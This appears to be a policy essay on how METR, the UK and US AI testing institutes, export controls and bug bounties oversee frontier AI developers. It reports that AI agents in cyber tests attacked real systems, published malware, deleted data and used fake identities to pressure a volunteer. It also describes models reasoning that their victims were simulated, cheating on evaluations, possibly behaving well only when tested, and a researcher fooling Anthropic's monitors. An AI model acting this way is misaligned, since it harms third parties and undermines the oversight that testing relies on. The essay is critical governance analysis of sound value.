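However, the agreement had a serious weakness. Any company could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, as long as the company had not yet approved the release of its information. Leaving silently would have done almost no harm to a company's reputation. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left.

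METR disclosed other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to them. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced these choices, and it did so again in August in its report on OpenAI.

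A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report*, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could also see the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Anthropic therefore had an outsider's warning about its monitoring before the summer.

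### Four incidents during testing

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, and added a fourth on 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to obtain a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in bounds, as a scope clause would.

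In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In a third, an internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the fourth, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

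Anthropic found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

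METR contributed to the discovery of the fourth incident before starting its investigation. Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts anyway, but preparing records for an outsider gave the company a reason to check whether the records were complete.

The fourth incident shows a limit of the scheduled reviews, since a reviewer who depends on a company for evidence can assess only what the company has noticed. In March 2026, METR took comfort from Opus 4.6's clean public record, but an early version of the model had already broken into real systems that January. This does not refute METR's point, because the break-in occurred during testing and involved an unfinished model, but METR would surely have wanted to know about it. Anthropic had not hidden the incident from METR, as it did not know about it either.

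METR's check of Mythos 5 before its release also concerned a different danger. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A test of what a model can do provides little evidence about whether it will attack a stranger's computer. Anthropic's own pre-release tests did not reveal the problem either.

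### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the models had attacked real targets by mistake. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

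By then, Anthropic had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. When the setting looked more real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

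Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its explanation before METR had reported anything, and the new explanation is much less flattering. But the earlier one went uncorrected for nearly six weeks. After an unforeseen failure, the public usually hears the company's explanation first, and the company may have formed it in a hurry. Anthropic says that wanting to disclose the incidents quickly limited its early analysis.

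Several of Anthropic's later judgements also need an outside check. Anthropic maintains that the incidents did not involve a new kind of misalignment. Based only on a preliminary look, it considers the fourth incident no worse than the others. It searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause.

### The investigation agreement

METR had already set out what such an investigation should cover in a proposal of 28 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions in the proposal. The first group concerns the misbehaviour itself. It largely overlaps with the first six questions in the OpenAI agreement, and also includes which safeguards were active and what the agents might have done in other circumstances. The second group concerns the causes of the misbehaviour, including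 whether particular training runs encouraged it and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

To answer these questions, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, they could remove parts of the training data and see how the model changed. METR acknowledged that all this might take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

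The agreement that Anthropic announced on 9 September gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR. OpenAI, by contrast, had limited METR and Redwood to seven questions and a fixed set of dates. Broader access is better suited to unforeseen misconduct because nobody can know in advance which records will matter. An agreement drafted in July around the three known incidents could easily have left out the transcripts that contained the fourth.

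The investigation was to last eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. Anthropic said publicly that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but this did not give METR a right to an extension. If METR found something alarming in the eighth week, Anthropic could decline to extend the agreement, and METR would have to publish what it had or appeal to Anthropic's statement. Going back on that statement would harm Anthropic's reputation, so the company would have some reason to honor it even if METR could not enforce it.

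Access to the models and training data would probably add the most. Anthropic has already analysed the transcripts at length, and one of the monitoring tools it later tried on them would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Rereading the model's written reasoning may therefore not explain why it behaved as it did. Independent experiments on the model and a search of its training data would be more likely to explain it.

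The agreement covers the four incidents. Anthropic planned to separately assess an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in its own testing of Mythos 5. On 9 October the company disclosed further cases, some involving the websites of American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes them as much less severe, with minimal real-world impact. The company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and notified each agency involved. Its severity rating may well be right, but outsiders can do little to check it.

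### The wait for findings

METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents. Its *Updates* had no such report on 23 November, and its home page featured none on 5 December, though it prominently featured the OpenAI investigation. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR has not published its own account of the access terms either, so the public knows them from Anthropic's description. The OpenAI investigation was narrow, which helped it go from agreement to publication in four weeks.

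METR's access to Anthropic has grown. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Several companies had earlier pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and office space, while Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

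The terms still vary a good deal between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an arrangement that predated the October announcement and let Anthropic veto the whole review. For the pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, subject to METR's final approval.

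| METR publication (2026) | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and their raw reasoning; non-public information on their use and monitoring | Could redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently before approving its release; could not veto the report |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal version of the August risk report | Could veto or redact the review; made no redactions |
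| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Extensive internal information | Could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Mythos 5.2 summary, 9 November | The model, plus some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit the text; METR approved the final version |

The work published on 5 November is the best indication of what deep access can achieve. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and reviewed the part of the company's August risk report on that subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

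METR could also compare the public version of the August report with the private one, which let it make a criticism that someone who saw only the public version could not have made. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

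But Anthropic used its redaction right extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

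On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive, but conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, arguing that the need to keep material unpublished was no reason to refuse to share it confidentially with a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. METR had seen the evidence because Anthropic had agreed to show it, but that agreement gave Parliament no right to see it.

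### Obligations on the testers

Anthropic also uses contracts to control outsiders who handle its models. After the incidents, it set requirements that testing partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has the stronger position here because it owns the models and can refuse access to partners that do not accept its conditions. METR lacks similar leverage over Anthropic because it cannot withhold anything that Anthropic needs to operate.

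As Anthropic summarises it, the rule applies when a partner runs such a model. But in the four incidents, the partner had built the exercises, and Anthropic describes them as tests that it regularly runs before a release. A rule about partners who run models would not by itself catch a faulty exercise that a partner builds and Anthropic runs. Anthropic says it has also hardened its own test environments, which would address that problem more directly. Neither measure gives rights to the organisations whose systems Claude entered, since they are not parties to the contracts.

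METR has to protect what companies show it. In February, METR (2026) described controls that prevent its researchers from viewing transcripts of models they are not authorised to see. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one of them, in March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, after a researcher put it on a personal server. They used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use large amounts of computing and it was not paying for the credits.

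In May, other attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, possibly hoping to gain access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database exposed. The database was supposed to hold only material from non-sensitive models but also contained some sensitive model output. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR believes that the attackers never discovered the flaw and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and increased its monitoring.

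Both incidents, which METR called near-misses, give AI companies a legitimate reason to be careful about what they share. METR's most sensitive category of data includes how companies train their models, when they plan to release them and what has gone wrong internally. An evaluator with employee-like access to several competitors is an attractive target. But a company can also cite security when it wants to refuse access for other reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether security was the real reason.

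The March theft also shows how METR depends on the companies it assesses. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on the financial side. It took no payment for the Mythos 5.2 evaluation, and it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But an AI developer had donated the stolen credits, and METR needs companies to keep providing access to their models. It also showed its account of the security incidents to several of them before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

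## Government institutes that test models by agreement

Two government bodies, like METR, need a developer's consent to test its unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes its mission as research to support the governance of advanced AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. Governments fund and direct both institutes, but neither has a statutory right to access a company's models, so both are contractual overseers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

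The institutes need a company's consent only when its model is not available to download. AISI has also compared the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it did not need the developers' consent because anyone can download these models.

### What is public about the agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. By the end of that year, it and AISI had jointly tested a model from each company before release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary.

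*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre, which was still called CAISI during the events described here, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

NIST's announcement is informative about what CAISI may test, but omits most of what would matter in a dispute.

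| Term | What NIST has announced |
|---|---|
| Access | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Setting | Testing can take place in classified environments, with evaluators from across government |
| Results | CAISI shares information with developers to encourage "voluntary product improvements" |
| Duration | Unpublished |
| CAISI's right to publish findings | Unpublished |
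| Withdrawal by either side | Unpublished |
| Remedy if a company breaks a promise | Unpublished |

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding. Parties usually use these to record their intentions without binding themselves, although a court would look at the wording and not only the title. If the current agreements are similar, a company could stop supplying models without breaching them. According to NIST, the parties drafted the May agreements to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. This should help with unforeseen misconduct, since CAISI may not need new terms for each new danger. But the company decides what a flexible term covers unless the agreements give that decision to CAISI.

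AISI's arrangements are also voluntary. Its website lists "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft announced on the same day as CAISI's new agreements. These arrangements can give AISI early access to models. In 2025, for example, AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it might act against its users' intentions.

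### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI, the overseer, was itself running the test in which its incident occurred, whereas outsiders examined what had gone wrong inside a company's tests in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* records that staff ended every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert.

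A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent created false identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept its code. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

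Mythos 5 appears to have misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but this rate is a poor guide to how often it would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the misbehavior came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs influenced each other because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left for them. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. The faulty instructions cannot fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

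AISI stopped the agents within an hour of noticing them, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. For up to three days, agents could act against strangers without anyone at AISI knowing. The institute had no real-time monitoring designed for this kind of test, and general network security caught the problem afterwards.

AISI had connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it normally did in cyber testing, to measure the models' full capabilities. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well. It wrote that the agents' conduct reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

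AISI had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the same day. By then there were good reasons to reconsider open internet access, although cheating on a test is much less serious than trying to deceive a stranger, and four days is not long to redesign an evaluation. AISI admits it did not revisit its earlier judgement quickly enough as models improved.

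### What AISI could do about it

AISI could do a lot without anyone's permission because the agents were running on its own machines. It stopped all related evaluations and cut its staff's access to the most capable models. It also told GitHub, the platform that hosts the software project, and the two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and alerted the users the agents had contacted. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. Those terms are also a contract, and their wording was broad enough to cover conduct that AISI had not foreseen.

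AISI published its account and a technical report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, whose scope the two were still working out. The government institute therefore planned to submit to contractual oversight itself, by a private group. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that AISI had searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

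The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests in progress and reassessed how it designed them. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that most evaluation work could resume. The pause was responsible, but for about two months Britain's main public tester of AI models was not running the kind of test that had uncovered the problem.

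AISI had much less authority over the developers. It could not order Anthropic to retrain Mythos 5, restrict it or withdraw it from the organisations already using it. It also could not demand the model's training records or require either developer to search its own logs for similar behaviour. If Anthropic or OpenAI had responded by ending AISI's access, AISI could have protested publicly but probably could not have stopped them.

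Neither company did so. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's public response that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. This was reasonable, given how AISI had set up the test, but it drew attention towards the evaluator and away from the model. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the company was analysing AISI's incident in depth along with those from its own testing, though AISI had no power to require this analysis.

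### Two analyses of the same conduct

AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up studies on 23 October. AISI (2026) investigated how far the incident was a failure of alignment, meaning the model's failure to act as intended and respect its limits. Better containment would be needed whatever the answer, since a secure test has to prevent harm even when the model misbehaves.

Its researchers built simulated copies of the original exercise, ran models in them, and asked the models what the task allowed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar but less prominent problems.

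In August, AISI had been unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. After the experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice seems sound, because a model that can always find a poor reason to think its victims are imaginary is dangerous whether or not it believes that reason. But the experiments also used simulations, so they cannot show exactly what the model would do to real people.

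Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine Mythos 5 runs in which AISI had found unsanctioned actions. The two organisations agreed on many findings, and both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a disagreement over whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could still be dangerous in ordinary use. Anthropic has the training records that would help settle the question, but AISI cannot compel it to share them.

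Even so, AISI was in a stronger position than METR and Redwood had been at OpenAI, because it held all the transcripts and could rerun Mythos 5 under different conditions. An overseer that runs a model itself depends less on the company for evidence, although it still needs the company to keep supplying the model.

AISI also used the incident to design a new kind of test. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A legislature would have struggled to add a new kind of misconduct to a statute in two months. But the finding did not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

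### A command from the Commerce Department

CAISI tests models with their developers' consent, but the Commerce Department, which it belongs to, can also issue orders. In June 2026 the department used export law to restrict a frontier model that was already on sale.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected cybersecurity organisations. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either version. The restriction applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not reliably check its users'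 nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter. Exporters normally check published rules to see whether they need a licence, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately tell a single company that it needs one for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, often before issuing broader public rules. A company that ignores one risks civil and criminal penalties. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, this letter was to stay in force until BIS revised or rescinded it.

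Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

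Like other general powers, both grounds set broad standards, so Commerce could invoke them without Congress having foreseen Fable 5. But it is doubtful that they authorized this order. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. And a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries is an odd basis for excluding every foreigner. These objections could have decided a court case. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June, which left a court much less reason to settle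 the question.

The factual basis for the order was also in dispute. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models, including competitors' models, could find the same vulnerabilities. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior administration official blamed the company's reaction, and that this reaction damaged the government's trust. The government did not publish its evidence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had followed the interagency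 and public notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology.

### How consent and command interacted

Anthropic had cooperated with the government before the release. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. If so, the approval did not legally protect Anthropic from another part of the same government.

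The testers and the regulator also had a working connection. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. On 2 June the president had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme through which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. S&P Global (2026) also reports Kessler's warning that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the scheme.

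A company that refuses to cooperate with CAISI therefore risks an order that could cut off its customers overnight, as well as damage to its reputation. But cooperating may give the department the evidence for such an order. Kessler's warning probably makes companies more willing to join the scheme, but it may also make them more guarded about what they reveal once they join. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that OpenAI, at the government's request, initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers. Nobody had ordered OpenAI to do this, but it had seen what an order could do when Anthropic received its letter two weeks earlier.

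The order ended in something close to an agreement. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public explanation for lifting the controls was the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Lutnick's letter also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

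These promises have some of the gaps of any incomplete contract. For instance, it is not obvious whether "malicious activity" includes an attack that a model carries out on its own during a test, as Mythos 5 did a few weeks later. But Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or if circumstances changed, which gives Commerce much of the residual control that CAISI and AISI lack. Anthropic can dispute what a promise means, but Commerce could again cut off foreign users' access to its models.

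Export control is still a clumsy way to deal with unforeseen misconduct. It restricts who may receive a model, whereas that summer's incidents concerned what models did when authorised users ran them. The licence requirement did not itself let Commerce order Anthropic to retrain Mythos 5 or hand over transcripts, although Commerce could bargain for these things by threatening to stop exports. American export controls would also not have directly protected the software volunteer whom the agent tried to deceive.

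### Grounds for trusting the institutes

The institutes have a better claim than METR to act for the public, because elected governments set them up and legislators can make ministers or senior officials explain their conduct. Kessler admitted in answer to such questions that there had been no interagency review. This accountability is weaker when outsiders don't know the terms of the arrangement. A member of Congress can ask CAISI why it did not publish a finding, but would be better able to judge the answer knowing whether CAISI's agreement with the company allowed publication.

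The institutes also have real expertise, and AISI has published results that embarrass the companies it depends on, including unflattering reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It has also been unusually frank about its own failings. However, AISI chose the tests it reported, and outsiders cannot tell whether it ever leaves something out because it is concerned about future access.

Government institutes may become more dependent on the companies as their partnerships expand. After the export controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a significant allocation of computing power for testing and research. This support would improve the evaluations, but it would also make it harder for the government to maintain the same standard if Anthropic withdrew it. METR faces the same difficulty with free computing.

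AISI's access also depends on the American government. The June order covered foreign persons everywhere, so on its face it required a licence for AISI's British staff to use Mythos 5. AISI ran its July tests only after Commerce had lifted the controls. If the controls had stayed in place, AISI might have lost access to the model even if neither it nor Anthropic wanted that.

Political control creates a different problem for CAISI. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, and Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled the company out, adding that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where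 they would answer to two of the president's advisers. Closer ties to the White House might help the centre get its warnings acted on. But a company on bad terms with the president would have more reason to fear that an unfavourable test result was political, and the public would have more reason to question a favourable result for a company on good terms.

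## Bug bounties and the reporting of AI flaws

Most people who notice an AI system misbehaving have no agreement with its developer. A bug bounty offers one to anybody. The company publishes rules and promises to pay people who follow them and report a flaw, and a reporter accepts the offer by doing so. Participants can't negotiate the terms, whereas METR could bargain with Anthropic over what it would see. Anthropic can change its bounty policy at any time, but the earlier version still governs flaws that people have already reported.

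The participant gets permission to do testing that might otherwise be illegal, and perhaps some money. Most programmes also offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against a researcher who follows stated rules. But as an outsider, she can't read the company's logs, question its staff, or make it fix what she finds. She may also have to wait before publishing, because bounties usually rely on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company first and the two agree on when to publish. This makes sense for an ordinary software flaw, since early publication would tell attackers about a flaw the company hasn't fixed yet.

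### What three developers pay for

OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in April 2023, covered only security because, the company said, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs" (quoted in TechTarget). OpenAI partly reversed this on 25 March 2026 by opening a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI 2026). Anthropic's current policy, dated 7 May 2026, still covers only security.

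In October 2023, Google published bug bounty criteria for its AI products (Google, 2023). The criteria covered behaviour that clearly qualified as a security or abuse issue and excluded problems Google already knew about. Two years later, Google opened a dedicated AI bug bounty programme, which SecurityWeek describes in *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

| | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Anthropic Bug Bounty, May 2026 | Google AI programme, October 2025 |
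|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways round account controls | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Security and abuse flaws in AI products |
| Excludes | Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other content-policy bypasses without demonstrable impact | Anything about model content and responses, including jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, prompt injections (text that hijacks a model) and alignment issues |
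| Other routes for excluded problems | Occasional private campaigns on particular harms | A separate email address for safety issues | Feedback forms inside the products |

OpenAI's programme is the broadest of the three for unforeseen misconduct. It covers any "potentially harmful action" that one of its agentic products takes, even if the action is not on the published list, as long as the report indicates plausible and material harm. OpenAI may also reward reports of flaws outside its categories case by case, if the flaws open a direct path to user harm and have discrete remedies. These clauses work like a general power in a statute, but OpenAI decides what they mean even though it is the company being overseen.

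Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose "the existence of or any details relating to" a vulnerability to anyone else until it confirms in writing that they can. Its policy sets no deadline for this, but refers researchers to the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the bounty. According to BestHub's unofficial summary, *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, participants in OpenAI's security bounty must keep details confidential until the company authorises disclosure, typically within 90 days. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with several additions.

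The safe harbours also differ. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action against a researcher who, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It generally presumes good faith if the researcher keeps to its research guidelines. The code-hosting company GitHub goes further. It treats research that complies with its bounty rules as authorised under computer-misuse and copyright law, and promises not to act against accidental violations.

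### A hypothetical report

Suppose a researcher finds a stranger's small public website where a company's AI agents appear to be coordinating with each other. She has read only public pages, and she cannot tell which model the agents run on or what instructions they had. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar case, in which two outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki by searching the open web.

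OpenAI's clause on unlisted harmful actions gives her report a fair chance of being in scope. But that clause covers agentic *products*, and the agents may not qualify. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model inside a test, which an outsider could not have known. The case-by-case clause might not help her either, because it concerns harm to users and the likely victim here is the website's owner. It would also be hard for her to propose a remedy for a system she has never seen.

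If the researcher reports to OpenAI, she probably has some legal protection, since BestHub's summary mentions a safe harbour that a researcher forfeits by making threats. In its announcement of the safety bounty, OpenAI commits to triaging submissions, but not to fixing the problem by a certain date, warning the website's owner or publishing anything.

Anthropic would probably rule her report out of scope and direct her to its email address for safety issues. If the agents had got out through a flaw in Anthropic's infrastructure, the report might qualify for the bounty, but only Anthropic would know whether they had. The classification matters because Anthropic promises people who report vulnerabilities that it will acknowledge a submission within three business days, evaluate it promptly and, if it decides that a vulnerability exists, take appropriate steps to address it as far as feasible.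 It does not clearly extend these promises to people who write to the safety address.

Under Anthropic's confidentiality rule, she is not supposed to tell a third party, including the website's owner, about a vulnerability until Anthropic confirms that she can. If her discovery doesn't count as a vulnerability, she is free to warn the owner, but the safe harbour may not cover her because it protects people who research and disclose vulnerabilities.

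Google would most likely treat the agents' behaviour as an alignment issue and pay nothing for the report. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the company asking people to report such issues "via in-product feedback". This is an odd route for someone who found the agents without using the product, and it puts Google under no obvious duty to reply. If the agents were damaging the site, she could argue that she had found an abuse issue. Her protection is doubtful. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared seven developers' policies that March and credited Google's Gemini with a bug bounty but no safe harbour.

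She also can't reproduce what she saw. Anthropic will not pay for a report without enough detail to reproduce the issue. That rule is sensible for software, where a researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw on demand. But if the agents were part of an internal test, only the company can rerun it.

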